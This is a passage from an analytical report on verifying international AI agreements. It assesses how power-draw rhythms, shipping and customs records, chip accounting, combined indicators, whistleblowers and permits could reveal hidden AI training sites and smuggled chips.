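Even operators with nothing to hide have good reasons to suppress the rhythm. Under the simulation's assumptions, the power draw of a site with 100,000 H100s would swing by about 40 MW roughly once a second. Repeated swings can damage electrical equipment and set off oscillations elsewhere on the grid. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the American utility Southern Company limits a facility's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. *EasyRider* reports that some new data centres have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause.

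Software, the chips themselves or equipment beside them can smooth the power draw. NVIDIA's GB200 systems have built-in controls that limit how fast power changes and how low it falls. The EasyRider prototype fits into a rack's power supply and spreads a sudden drop in power over tens of seconds. The operator of the 100 MW cluster chose smoothing software that is always on.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how well the tracker detects training runs when equipment between the chips and the meter suppresses the swings in power. When the equipment removed half of the swing at frequencies near the run's rhythm, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90 to 100 percent of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the tracker found only 45 to 63 percent of runs. They did not simulate a site with completely flat power, where the meter would have no rhythm to record.

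A site whose power draw has no rhythm may therefore still be training a model. Moving the meter closer to the chips helps if the smoothing equipment is elsewhere in the building, but not if the chips themselves draw steady power.

Training will likely become harder to detect at the site meter as power smoothing becomes standard, even if nobody is trying to evade detection. Power draw at today's sites has a regular rhythm partly because engineers haven't yet removed it.

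### Rhythms without training

A classifier can also mistake other loads for training, because other equipment and programs can repeat a cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested several such loads, including a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth. They used three classifiers that combined several measurements of each recording. All three labelled these loads as training in at least 97 percent of cases.

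The controller that manages a chip's power is a realistic example. On a single NVIDIA A100, it caused a measured fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. This fluctuation should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized. Across 100,000 chips, their combined fluctuation would be only about 316 times that of one chip, while a training rhythm would be 100,000 times its single-chip size.

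Legitimate inference is harder to rule out. A company that tests a model on a large set of questions may process them in equal batches, with all the chips starting and stopping together. If this work produces the same power readings as training, a better classifier can't separate the two, and the verifier would need other evidence, such as the operator's records or an inspection. The rate of false alarms across many sites depends on how common such loads are, which can't be estimated from the simulation.

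The rhythm of the power draw also doesn't reveal how much computing a run has used, although the proposed limits are in FLOP. The tracker could also detect runs that a site may be allowed to do, such as fine-tuning models or training small ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on hidden computing from a site's power readings. They describe this limit as weak against an operator trying to cheat, but Kimpson reports that it becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure its power use.

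## Shipping, flight and customs records of chips and equipment

A site must receive its hardware before it can draw power or give off heat, so trade records could reveal a buildup months earlier than a power meter or a satellite. Customs data have helped expose smuggled AI chips. But prosecutors, reporters and informants uncovered most documented cases, and none is known to have started with ship or flight tracking.

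### What has to move

The 100,000 H100s in the worked example need 12,500 servers, along with transformers, chillers and, if the site generates its own power, turbines. Anything shipped legally across a border needs a customs declaration that lists its value, its weight and a code for the type of goods. Nearly all countries use the same first six digits of the code. Shipping companies also issue a bill of lading, a receipt that names the sender, recipient and cargo, and airlines issue a similar document called an air waybill.

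Governments usually publish only monthly trade totals by product code and country. Data companies collect individual shipment records from some countries and sell them. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the position signals of ships (AIS) and aircraft (ADS-B), but these signals don't include a cargo list.

Large power transformers are easy to spot in transit because they can weigh hundreds of tonnes and usually travel by sea and then on special road or rail vehicles. But utilities and factories buy them too, and a country that makes its own, as China does, doesn't need to import them. An order for thousands of AI servers is more telling because far fewer buyers need that many, but it is harder to spot because each server fits on an ordinary pallet.

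### How many flights 100,000 chips need

Chips are so valuable for their weight that they normally go by air. NVIDIA's eight-chip server weighs about 170 kg in its packaging, and a large freighter such as the Boeing 777F carries about 100 tonnes:

12,500 servers × 170 kg ÷ 100,000 kg ≈ 21 flights

Epoch AI's conversion figures imply that one NVIDIA B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 40,000 B200s would provide about the same computing capacity as 100,000 H100s. They would fill 5,000 servers, each weighing about as much as an H100 server, and those servers would fill about nine aircraft.

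On a route with ten freighters a day, 21 flights over three months would be about 2 percent of the traffic. The share is smaller at a major airport. Taoyuan, Taiwan's main airport, handles more than 2 million tonnes of cargo a year, or about 6,000 tonnes a day. All 12,500 servers would equal a third of the airport's cargo for one day, or 0.4 percent of its cargo for three months.

The servers could also travel among other cargo on scheduled flights. In two-tonne lots, they would need about 1,000 flights, and the flight tracks would look the same with or without them. A series of unusual flights to a remote airfield would be more informative, but a government could use military aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

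The shipment's value is only slightly easier to notice than its weight. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods from January to August 2026, and that data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of this. Taiwan therefore exported about $790 million of these machines a day, so the $3 billion buildup would equal about four days of those exports.

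### What ship tracking can measure

Large ships on international voyages must broadcast Automatic Identification System (AIS) signals. These include the ship's draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline, which the crew enters by hand. An analyst can estimate the weight of the cargo a ship loaded in port from the increase in its draught between arrival and departure.

*World Seaborne Trade in Real Time* (Cerdeiro, Komaromi and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, used machine learning on ship-tracking data to identify ports, reconstruct voyages and estimate trade volumes. The estimates fitted official statistics well for the world and for many countries, but some countries needed further work. The IMF and the University of Oxford now run PortWatch, a public platform with daily estimates for individual ports.

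Estimates that fit total seaborne trade well don't help much with chips, because they are in tonnes. The largest container ships are about 400 metres long and 60 metres wide, and sit one centimetre lower for roughly every 200 tonnes of extra cargo. Loading all 12,500 servers onto one such ship would lower it by about 11 cm. AIS records draught in steps of 10 cm, so the servers would change the recorded draught by about one step.

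Some ships don't appear in public AIS tracking data. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records and found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels were missing from the records. Many of these ships may have had no legal duty to broadcast, so a missing signal is weak evidence that a ship is hiding something.

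### What customs totals can show

Customs totals measure value, which makes them suited to tracking expensive goods. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, as a proxy for AI chips and code 847180 for servers. In 2023, countries imported $304 billion of goods under the chip code and $35 billion under the server code. A $3 billion buildup would equal about 1 percent of the chip total but 9 percent of the server total, so it would be much easier to notice under the server code. World Trade Atlas cautions that broad codes of this kind can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

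A buildup is easier to see in trade between two countries. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The increase equals the price of about 47,000 H100s at about $31,000 each.

Malaysia had legitimate reasons to import so many computers. TrendForce (2025) describes server factories in the state of Johor, including a Super Micro plant that could ship up to 5,000 racks a month, and reports that global technology companies were building data centres in the country. Buyers were also stocking up before a new American export rule. The United States still suspected that some chips were going on to China and, as Fortune (2025) reports, asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips. The trade figures clearly showed the surge in imports, but not where the computers ended up.

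Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate how much AI computing each country has acquired. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The method relies on factories in Taiwan packaging nearly all advanced AI chips, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share of the number of chips is higher, about 18 percent, because many of its chips are less powerful. An analyst who knew only how many chips a country had imported could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by almost a factor of two.

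### Comparing both sides of a trade

Each legal shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. Analysts can compare these "mirror" records to find goods that one side has misreported. The import value is normally a little higher because it includes freight and insurance. For trade between the United States and China, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the combined gap for 2018 to 2024 at only 1.3 percent, but notes that the gap changed markedly during that period.

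The gap for servers from Malaysia is far larger. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s.

Smuggling would explain why the goods appear in only one country's customs records. American export controls give the seller a reason to hide the destination, but selling the chips is legal in China, so the importer has less reason to lie.

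The pattern could also have an innocent explanation. Customs offices generally record imports by country of origin, so China may count a server assembled in Malaysia as a Malaysian import even if it arrived through Hong Kong. Malaysia may have recorded the same server as an export to Hong Kong. CFR describes the same effect in American trade with China. Juniewicz says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

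This method applies to past trade and depends on at least one country reporting honestly. A government hiding a buildup could leave the imports out of its published statistics, which would make the seller's country the only source.

### Records of single shipments

Individual shipment records can identify the chip model and the companies involved. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research organisation in Washington, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

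Those 50 shipments were worth about as much as 430 H100s, less than 0.1% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, so its search would miss a shipment labeled "computer parts". It says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

Government purchasing records can show where chips went after they arrived. C4ADS searched Chinese records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutions that had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts with companies that had no NVIDIA credentials.

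### How smuggling cases came to light

Export-control cases are the best available test of whether anyone notices chips that move in secret. The table covers the main cases from 2024 to 2026. Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compiled indictments and press investigations. Many are allegations that no court has ruled on.

| Case | Alleged size | What exposed it, as far as is public |
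|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 chips, $2.5 billion | US criminal investigation, after officials had put shipments on hold |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips missing | Reporters compared imports with NVIDIA's inventory |
| Singapore arrests | $390 million of servers | Anonymous tip, then a police investigation |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 chips | Press investigation |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 chips | Press investigation |
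| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | US criminal investigation |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 chips | US criminal investigation |
| Janford Realtor | 400 chips | US criminal investigation |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | 72 servers, $13 million | Customs seizure |
| C4ADS shipments | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | Trade and corporate records |

The Singapore figure comes from the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Singapore's law minister said at the time that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip. The OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that the shippers had declared the servers as computer components, but does not mention what led customs officers to the shipment.

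The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of selling servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but it suggests that at least half of the total did.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best example of how trade data can be used. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips since 2023, while NVIDIA counted servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI allows that none of the chips may have gone to China. From the import records alone, Megaspeed would have looked like a fast-growing cloud company. The discrepancy emerged because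 NVIDIA could also count the servers, which would be impossible at a site closed to outsiders.

Trade data may have played a larger part than the table suggests. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), lists the sources that American export-control officials use: trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, self-reports by companies, and checks on buyers abroad. Court papers may not reveal which source came first in a given case.

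An inspection doesn't guarantee detection. William's order was so large that NVIDIA sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment, according to the reporting Epoch AI used. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes private messages that show how smugglers supplied buyers in China and Russia.

Tracking the chips themselves would make detection depend less on luck. CSET's researchers compared five ways to check a chip's location, and only two met their standards. These were physical inspection and measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers, which limits how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for AI chips. Built-in checks could expose a diverted chip without any shipping record, but would not help with older chips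 that lack the function.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. To get from there to a total, Epoch AI has to estimate how many of those chips really reached China and how many cases nobody has found. A simplified version of its calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

If half of the 282,000 alleged chips arrived and the detection rate is 25 percent, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000. The total would be about 176,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.4 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

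The detection rate matters most and has the weakest support. Epoch AI chose 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because one arrest can reveal years of earlier sales. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Epoch AI also estimated the total from sales within China, by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that each might sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, the median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents over 2024–25, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

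The table compares Epoch AI's combined result with two earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Median in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

CNAS (2025) gives its own result as about 140,000 chips. The number of H100-equivalents is lower because some of the chips were older A100s.

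The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the same work. Epoch AI's combined range is narrower than the range of either of its two inputs, partly because it averages random draws from both. Averaging cancels independent errors, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

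Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and a third of China's. Even its low estimate of 290,000 is nearly three times the figure in the worked example. Nobody has published a list of the buildings that house those chips.

### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting avoids the need to observe any shipment. The analyst estimates how many chips manufacturers have made and subtracts those with a known owner:

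residual = chips made − chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to named companies, which leaves 4.5 million. About 1.12 million of those belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, and treat the million or so that would remain as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

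That limit would allow ten buildups the size of the worked example. The limit has also grown since. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would grow to about 66 million by early December 2026 at that rate.

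| | Share of chips in the original count | Same share of 66 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to named companies | 78% | 51 million |
| Chinese customers | 6% | 4 million |
| Other and unknown owners | 17% | 11 million |
| Untraceable after further work | About 5% | About 3 million |

The last row is part of the two rows above it. This update is crude because it applies shares of chips to computing capacity and assumes those shares haven't changed. They probably have, since the five largest cloud and technology companies increased their share of the world's AI computing from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. If that trend has continued, the residual is now a smaller share of the stock, but it could still be much larger in absolute terms than it was a year ago.

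Production figures are also uncertain, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies partly on analysts' estimates and news coverage. As with total power, an error of 1 percent could hide all the chips in the worked example. Counting components could provide a check on these figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of the advanced chip wafers, memory and packaging that the leading AI chip designers use. Only three companies make the necessary memory and one dominates the packaging, so their records could show whether the chip count is about right.

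Timing causes a larger error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be when they reach a server assembler. Assembly, delivery and installation can then take weeks or months. When the stock doubles every seven months, chips sold in the past month make up about 9 percent of it, or 6 million H100-equivalents in the updated count. At any moment, many times more chips are legitimately on their way to data centres than a hidden site would need.

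Some chips wait much longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were stored in Hong Kong while their owners waited for permission to send them to mainland China. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so this stockpile had nearly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in two years.

The residual is not a strict upper limit on hidden capacity either, because a chip with a known owner can still be missing. Megaspeed's chips had a known buyer, but NVIDIA did not find 50,000 of them where it looked. Epoch AI's data record who owns a chip, but not its location or user. Epoch AI bases its figure for Chinese customers on reported sales and doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips in it, so those chips are counted either among the unknown owners or under the name of a company that no longer has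 them.

Public records of Chinese sites can't fill the gap. Federal Reserve economists (2026) treat data on China's AI computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China publishes little.

### When a country makes its own chips

Chips made and used in the same country don't cross a border, so they leave no customs declaration or air waybill, and there are no records from a second country to compare. They also don't appear in NVIDIA's sales. An analyst has to estimate production from information about the factories, which a government can keep secret.

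China is the main example, and its output is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as NVIDIA in 2026. If recent growth continues, the world will add about 50 million H100-equivalents that year. If NVIDIA supplies half of them, 4 percent of its output would still be one million, ten times as many as in the worked example.

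A large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, already runs on Huawei chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which would give Horinger close to 80,000 H100-equivalents. A site like this can be visible from above, like other large data centres, but it would involve no imports of finished AI chips that could prompt someone to look for it.

Chip factories still depend on imports, so trade records can remain useful earlier in the supply chain. Epoch AI describes American controls on chipmaking equipment as a major obstacle to production in China, and expects Huawei's output, as a share of NVIDIA's, to fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Deliveries of these machines and of memory are therefore easier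 to monitor than deliveries of servers, and they limit how many advanced chips a country can make.

The accuracy of the ceiling depends on the estimate of what the factories make with their equipment. They may also make phone processors on the same production lines, and the share of chips that work can change from year to year. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect that to change if breaking an agreement comes to require much less computing, since simpler factories could then make the chips. They still think such a factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

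## Why accurate totals do not make reliable detection, and what combining indicators adds

CREA's first estimate of the EU's annual emissions typically changes by about a quarter of a percent once fuller data arrive. No method of finding hidden AI computing has a comparable record. Sharper satellite images or faster meters would close only part of the gap, because the emissions estimate adds up known sources, whereas finding hidden computing requires judging whether each building contains unreported computing.

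### Adding up and searching

An emissions nowcast starts from a benchmark total, so its daily data only have to show the change since that benchmark. When the next official figure comes out, researchers can measure their error and adjust the method. Nobody has ever counted all the undeclared AI sites in a country, so a search for them has no benchmark to start from, and no later figure will show how many it missed.

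Nowcasters also know who the emitters are. They can use other countries' traffic data to fill in what is missing for one country because they know that it has roads and burns petrol. Investigators searching for hidden sites do not know whether their list of sites is complete.

When estimates with independent errors are added together, the errors partly cancel. Suppose an analyst estimates the power of 100 data centres of 150 MW each, with an error of 20 percent, or 30 MW, per site. The total is 15,000 MW with an error of only 300 MW, or 2 percent, although the error for each site is still 20 percent. If the analyst missed another data centre of the same size, the total would be 1 percent too low, which is well within its margin of error.

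Most errors in emissions data also have causes unrelated to the method, such as a late report or a traffic curve fitted to the wrong city. Governments may care how their emissions look, but grid operators and airlines record generation and flights for other reasons. The operator of a hidden site, however, can read the same research as the inspectors and work to weaken whichever signal the inspectors rely on. A detection rate measured on ordinary data centres is therefore a best case for hidden ones.

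Errors in a nowcast are usually discovered, but a missed site may not be. Inspectors who find 20 hidden sites can't tell from that count how many they missed. If their detection rate is 95 percent, about one more site remains, and if it is 50 percent, about 20 more do. Epoch AI faced this problem when it had to assume a detection rate for chip smuggling.

Inspectors can put an upper limit on how many hidden sites were missed by visiting sites that no method has flagged, but the limit is loose. If they visit 300 of these sites at random and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged sites hide AI chips. If there are 10,000 unflagged sites, nearly 100 could still hide chips. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single hidden site among the 10,000, inspectors would have to visit 9,500. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager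 and colleagues, 2025) lists the greater difficulty of proving that something is absent than that it is present among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose one of 10,000 candidate sites hides AI chips, and an indicator has a detection rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It will almost certainly flag the hidden site, but also about 100 others. Any given flag therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being correct.

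The effect of further indicators is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and each indicator of this quality multiplies them by 99. After one flag they are about 1 to 101. A second flag makes them roughly even, and a third raises them to about 97 to 1, or a 99 percent chance. This multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent, meaning a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely.

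The number of candidate sites matters as much as the quality of the indicators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A search for as few as 16 H100s would have to cover the 1.22 million American electricity accounts that use at least that much power. The table gives the chance that a site flagged by every indicator is the hidden one, assuming each group contains one hidden site.

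| Candidates | One indicator | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1.22 million | 0.008% | 0.8% | 44% |

The first two rows are realistic only if the hidden site is on a list of data centres. If it could be in a building listed as something else, there are many more candidates.

A detection rate of 99 percent is also generous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) bases its model of secret nuclear programmes on a target of about 90 percent, which it attributes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That target is for significant diversions of nuclear material, which inspectors can detect by comparing the material with a declared inventory. The model applies it to undeclared enrichment plants, which assumes that a search without an inventory works just as well.

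Suppose instead that each of three independent indicators detects 90 percent of hidden sites and has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. If inspectors visit only sites that all three flag, about 90 percent of those flags will be correct, but the search will miss the hidden site 27 percent of the time. If they visit every site that any of the three flags, they will almost never miss it but will visit about 590 innocent sites. Adding indicators improves this trade-off but does not remove it.

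### When power and heat are the same evidence

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the stack can cover them all if the holes are in different places. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and describe power records and satellite images as independent. They reason that a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power, and that one that looks unusual may draw an ordinary amount.

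That reasoning is weakest for false alarms, because power records and cooling equipment both reflect how much electricity a site uses. A cryptocurrency mine or a cold store will look suspicious to an analyst who studies its power records and to another who studies its cooling units. The second analyst has only confirmed that the site uses a lot of electricity, which the power records already showed.

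Even a small overlap in false alarms greatly reduces the benefit of combining indicators. The next table again uses one hidden site among 10,000 and indicators with a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It varies the share of the power indicator's 100 false alarms that the heat indicator repeats. The last column adds a third indicator that is independent of both.

| False alarms that heat repeats | Innocent sites with both flags | Chance that a double flag is right | With a third, independent flag |
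|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 50 | 2% | 66% |
| 100% | 100 | 1% | 50% |

In the second row, the correlation between the two indicators among innocent sites is about 0.09, on a scale where 1 means they always agree. Even this correlation, which many researchers would call negligible, cuts the chance that a site flagged by both indicators is a real hidden site from 50 percent to 9 percent. For power and heat, the overlap is probably much higher than 10 percent, although nobody has measured it.

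The claim of independence holds up better for missed sites, where one method can cover another's gaps, as in the cheese comparison. A facility that generates its own power disappears from grid records but becomes easier to see from above, because it needs turbines as well as cooling. At 35 percent efficiency, turbines that supply 1 GW of electricity also give off about 1.9 GW of waste heat.

Combining indicators helps less with small sites, because if one method misses a site for its size, the others probably will too. A small site draws little power and gives off little heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it also employs fewer people and leaves fewer public records. A government can cause a similar problem, since it may control the grid data, building permits and customs records at once.

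This also affects estimates of how many sites a search has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. If one search finds 20 sites, a second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two searches have found 25 different sites, so about five remain. But if neither search can detect sites below 10 MW, the estimate covers only sites above that size.

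An indicator that doesn't depend on electricity use is therefore worth more than another measurement of it. A cold store has no reason to buy thousands of AI servers, so purchase records could rule out most of the innocent sites that look suspicious in both power and heat data. A report from someone who has worked inside a building could do the same.

### How small a site can anyone find

Published judgments of the smallest detectable site range from 16 chips to more than 10,000. The table compares two sets of ratings, with all sizes in H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten rate each method with and without deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues rate methods for international verification, in which foreign inspectors check a government's declarations.

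| Method | Koopmanschap and Barten, no concealment | Koopmanschap and Barten, with concealment | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Work at 10,000 and above | Partly work at 100,000 | Very useful at 10,000 and above, somewhat at 1,000 |
| Images from aircraft | Work at 10,000 and above, partly at 1,000 | Partly work at 100,000 | Rated together with satellites |
| Power monitoring | Works at 100,000, partly at 10,000 and 1,000 | Partly works at 100,000 | Very useful at 10,000 and above |

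Without concealment, the two papers nearly agree about images. Both put the limit around 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which cooling equipment becomes distinctive.

They disagree more about power. Scher and colleagues argue that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would also be visible. This argument is convincing for sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, but a site with 10,000 H100s draws only about 10 MW.

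Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady load of about 10 MW could also belong to a paper mill, a chip factory or a large hospital. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. An analyst with only power data could not tell an AI site from any of these.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after a site is flagged. Scher and colleagues assume that inspectors can visit any site with unusual power use, including every aluminium smelter if necessary. The indicator then only has to produce a list short enough to check, and 137 mines is short enough. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a large, steady load identifies the site by itself, which it does not.

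The two papers also differ in how they treat concealment. Scher and colleagues describe today's large data centres, nearly all of which belong to companies with no reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. This is a cautious claim about what inspectors could prove, and it does not mean that such a site would probably escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten consider 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide and call for more research on concealment.

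Parshall reaches a far lower limit of 16 chips. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Parshall looks for loads that stay high day and night, but they disagree about how many ordinary customers have such loads. Koopmanschap and Barten think a steady 100 kW would blend in with millions of mid-size businesses that use refrigeration, run telephone equipment or work around the clock. Parshall compared average with peak demand in building data and found that fewer than 1 percent of the measured buildings drew power as steadily as an AI site.

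Parshall's limit also applies only to a domestic search with trusted meters, while Koopmanschap and Barten's limits under concealment apply to a search against an adversary.

Small sites matter more if many of them can efficiently train one model together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can spread a training run over many locations with little loss of efficiency, which means inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. If spreading a run proves much less efficient, a violator would need larger sites and satellites would be more useful. Parshall finds only small losses in most simulated cases, but notes that nobody knows the exact loss at the scale of the largest models.

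The danger of a missed site also depends on what other AI projects are doing. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, Plan A, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, puts about 99 percent of AI computing in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining one percent of an estimated 66 million H100-equivalents would still be 660,000, more than six times the number in the worked example. Plan A's defenders reply that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones.

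That reply works only while the declared projects keep advancing. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require them to stop, and then even a slow secret project could take the lead. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the plan's developers had differing intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### People, permits and inspections

Some researchers would rather rely on people than on physical signals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification, three of which depend on staff: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites as supplementary, because a determined government could evade them even if they were done well.

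Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

A secret project could manage with far fewer people. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two technicians could maintain the roughly 130 sites needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But electricians, internet providers and staff at the host buildings might notice something unusual. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of engineers needed, although people would probably still build the data centres and lead the projects.

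A project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that everyone stayed silent would be about 6 percent for 287 people and 82 percent for 20. The 1 percent is invented, and the chances are probably not independent because, as with power and heat, one cause can affect them all. An employer who selects loyal staff and watches them closely makes everyone less likely to report.

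Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how well they lie. Both consider these methods quick to set up because they need no new hardware. Past cases are encouraging. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of its own inspectors, according to Baker and colleagues, and an anonymous tip prompted the investigation into smuggled servers in Singapore.

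A formal whistleblower programme would need more than a telephone line. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false claims. They also suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers, so that a government can't easily cut off contact. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage people to come forward.

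A tip's value also depends on who receives it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities. They reverse these ratings for interviews, except at the smallest sites. Domestic authorities can question technicians and suppliers freely, but foreign inspectors would be limited to spot checks and might learn of a state project only if someone volunteered the information.

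Permits can reveal a site before it is built, and can also explain why an innocent site looks suspicious. For example, inspectors have less reason to visit a building with a steady power load if it has a permit for industrial refrigeration. But a permit records what an operator asked to do, which may differ from what it does, and a government hiding a site can issue false permits. The Federation of American Scientists concluded from its two case studies that analysts should not rely on permits, official timelines or company statements alone.

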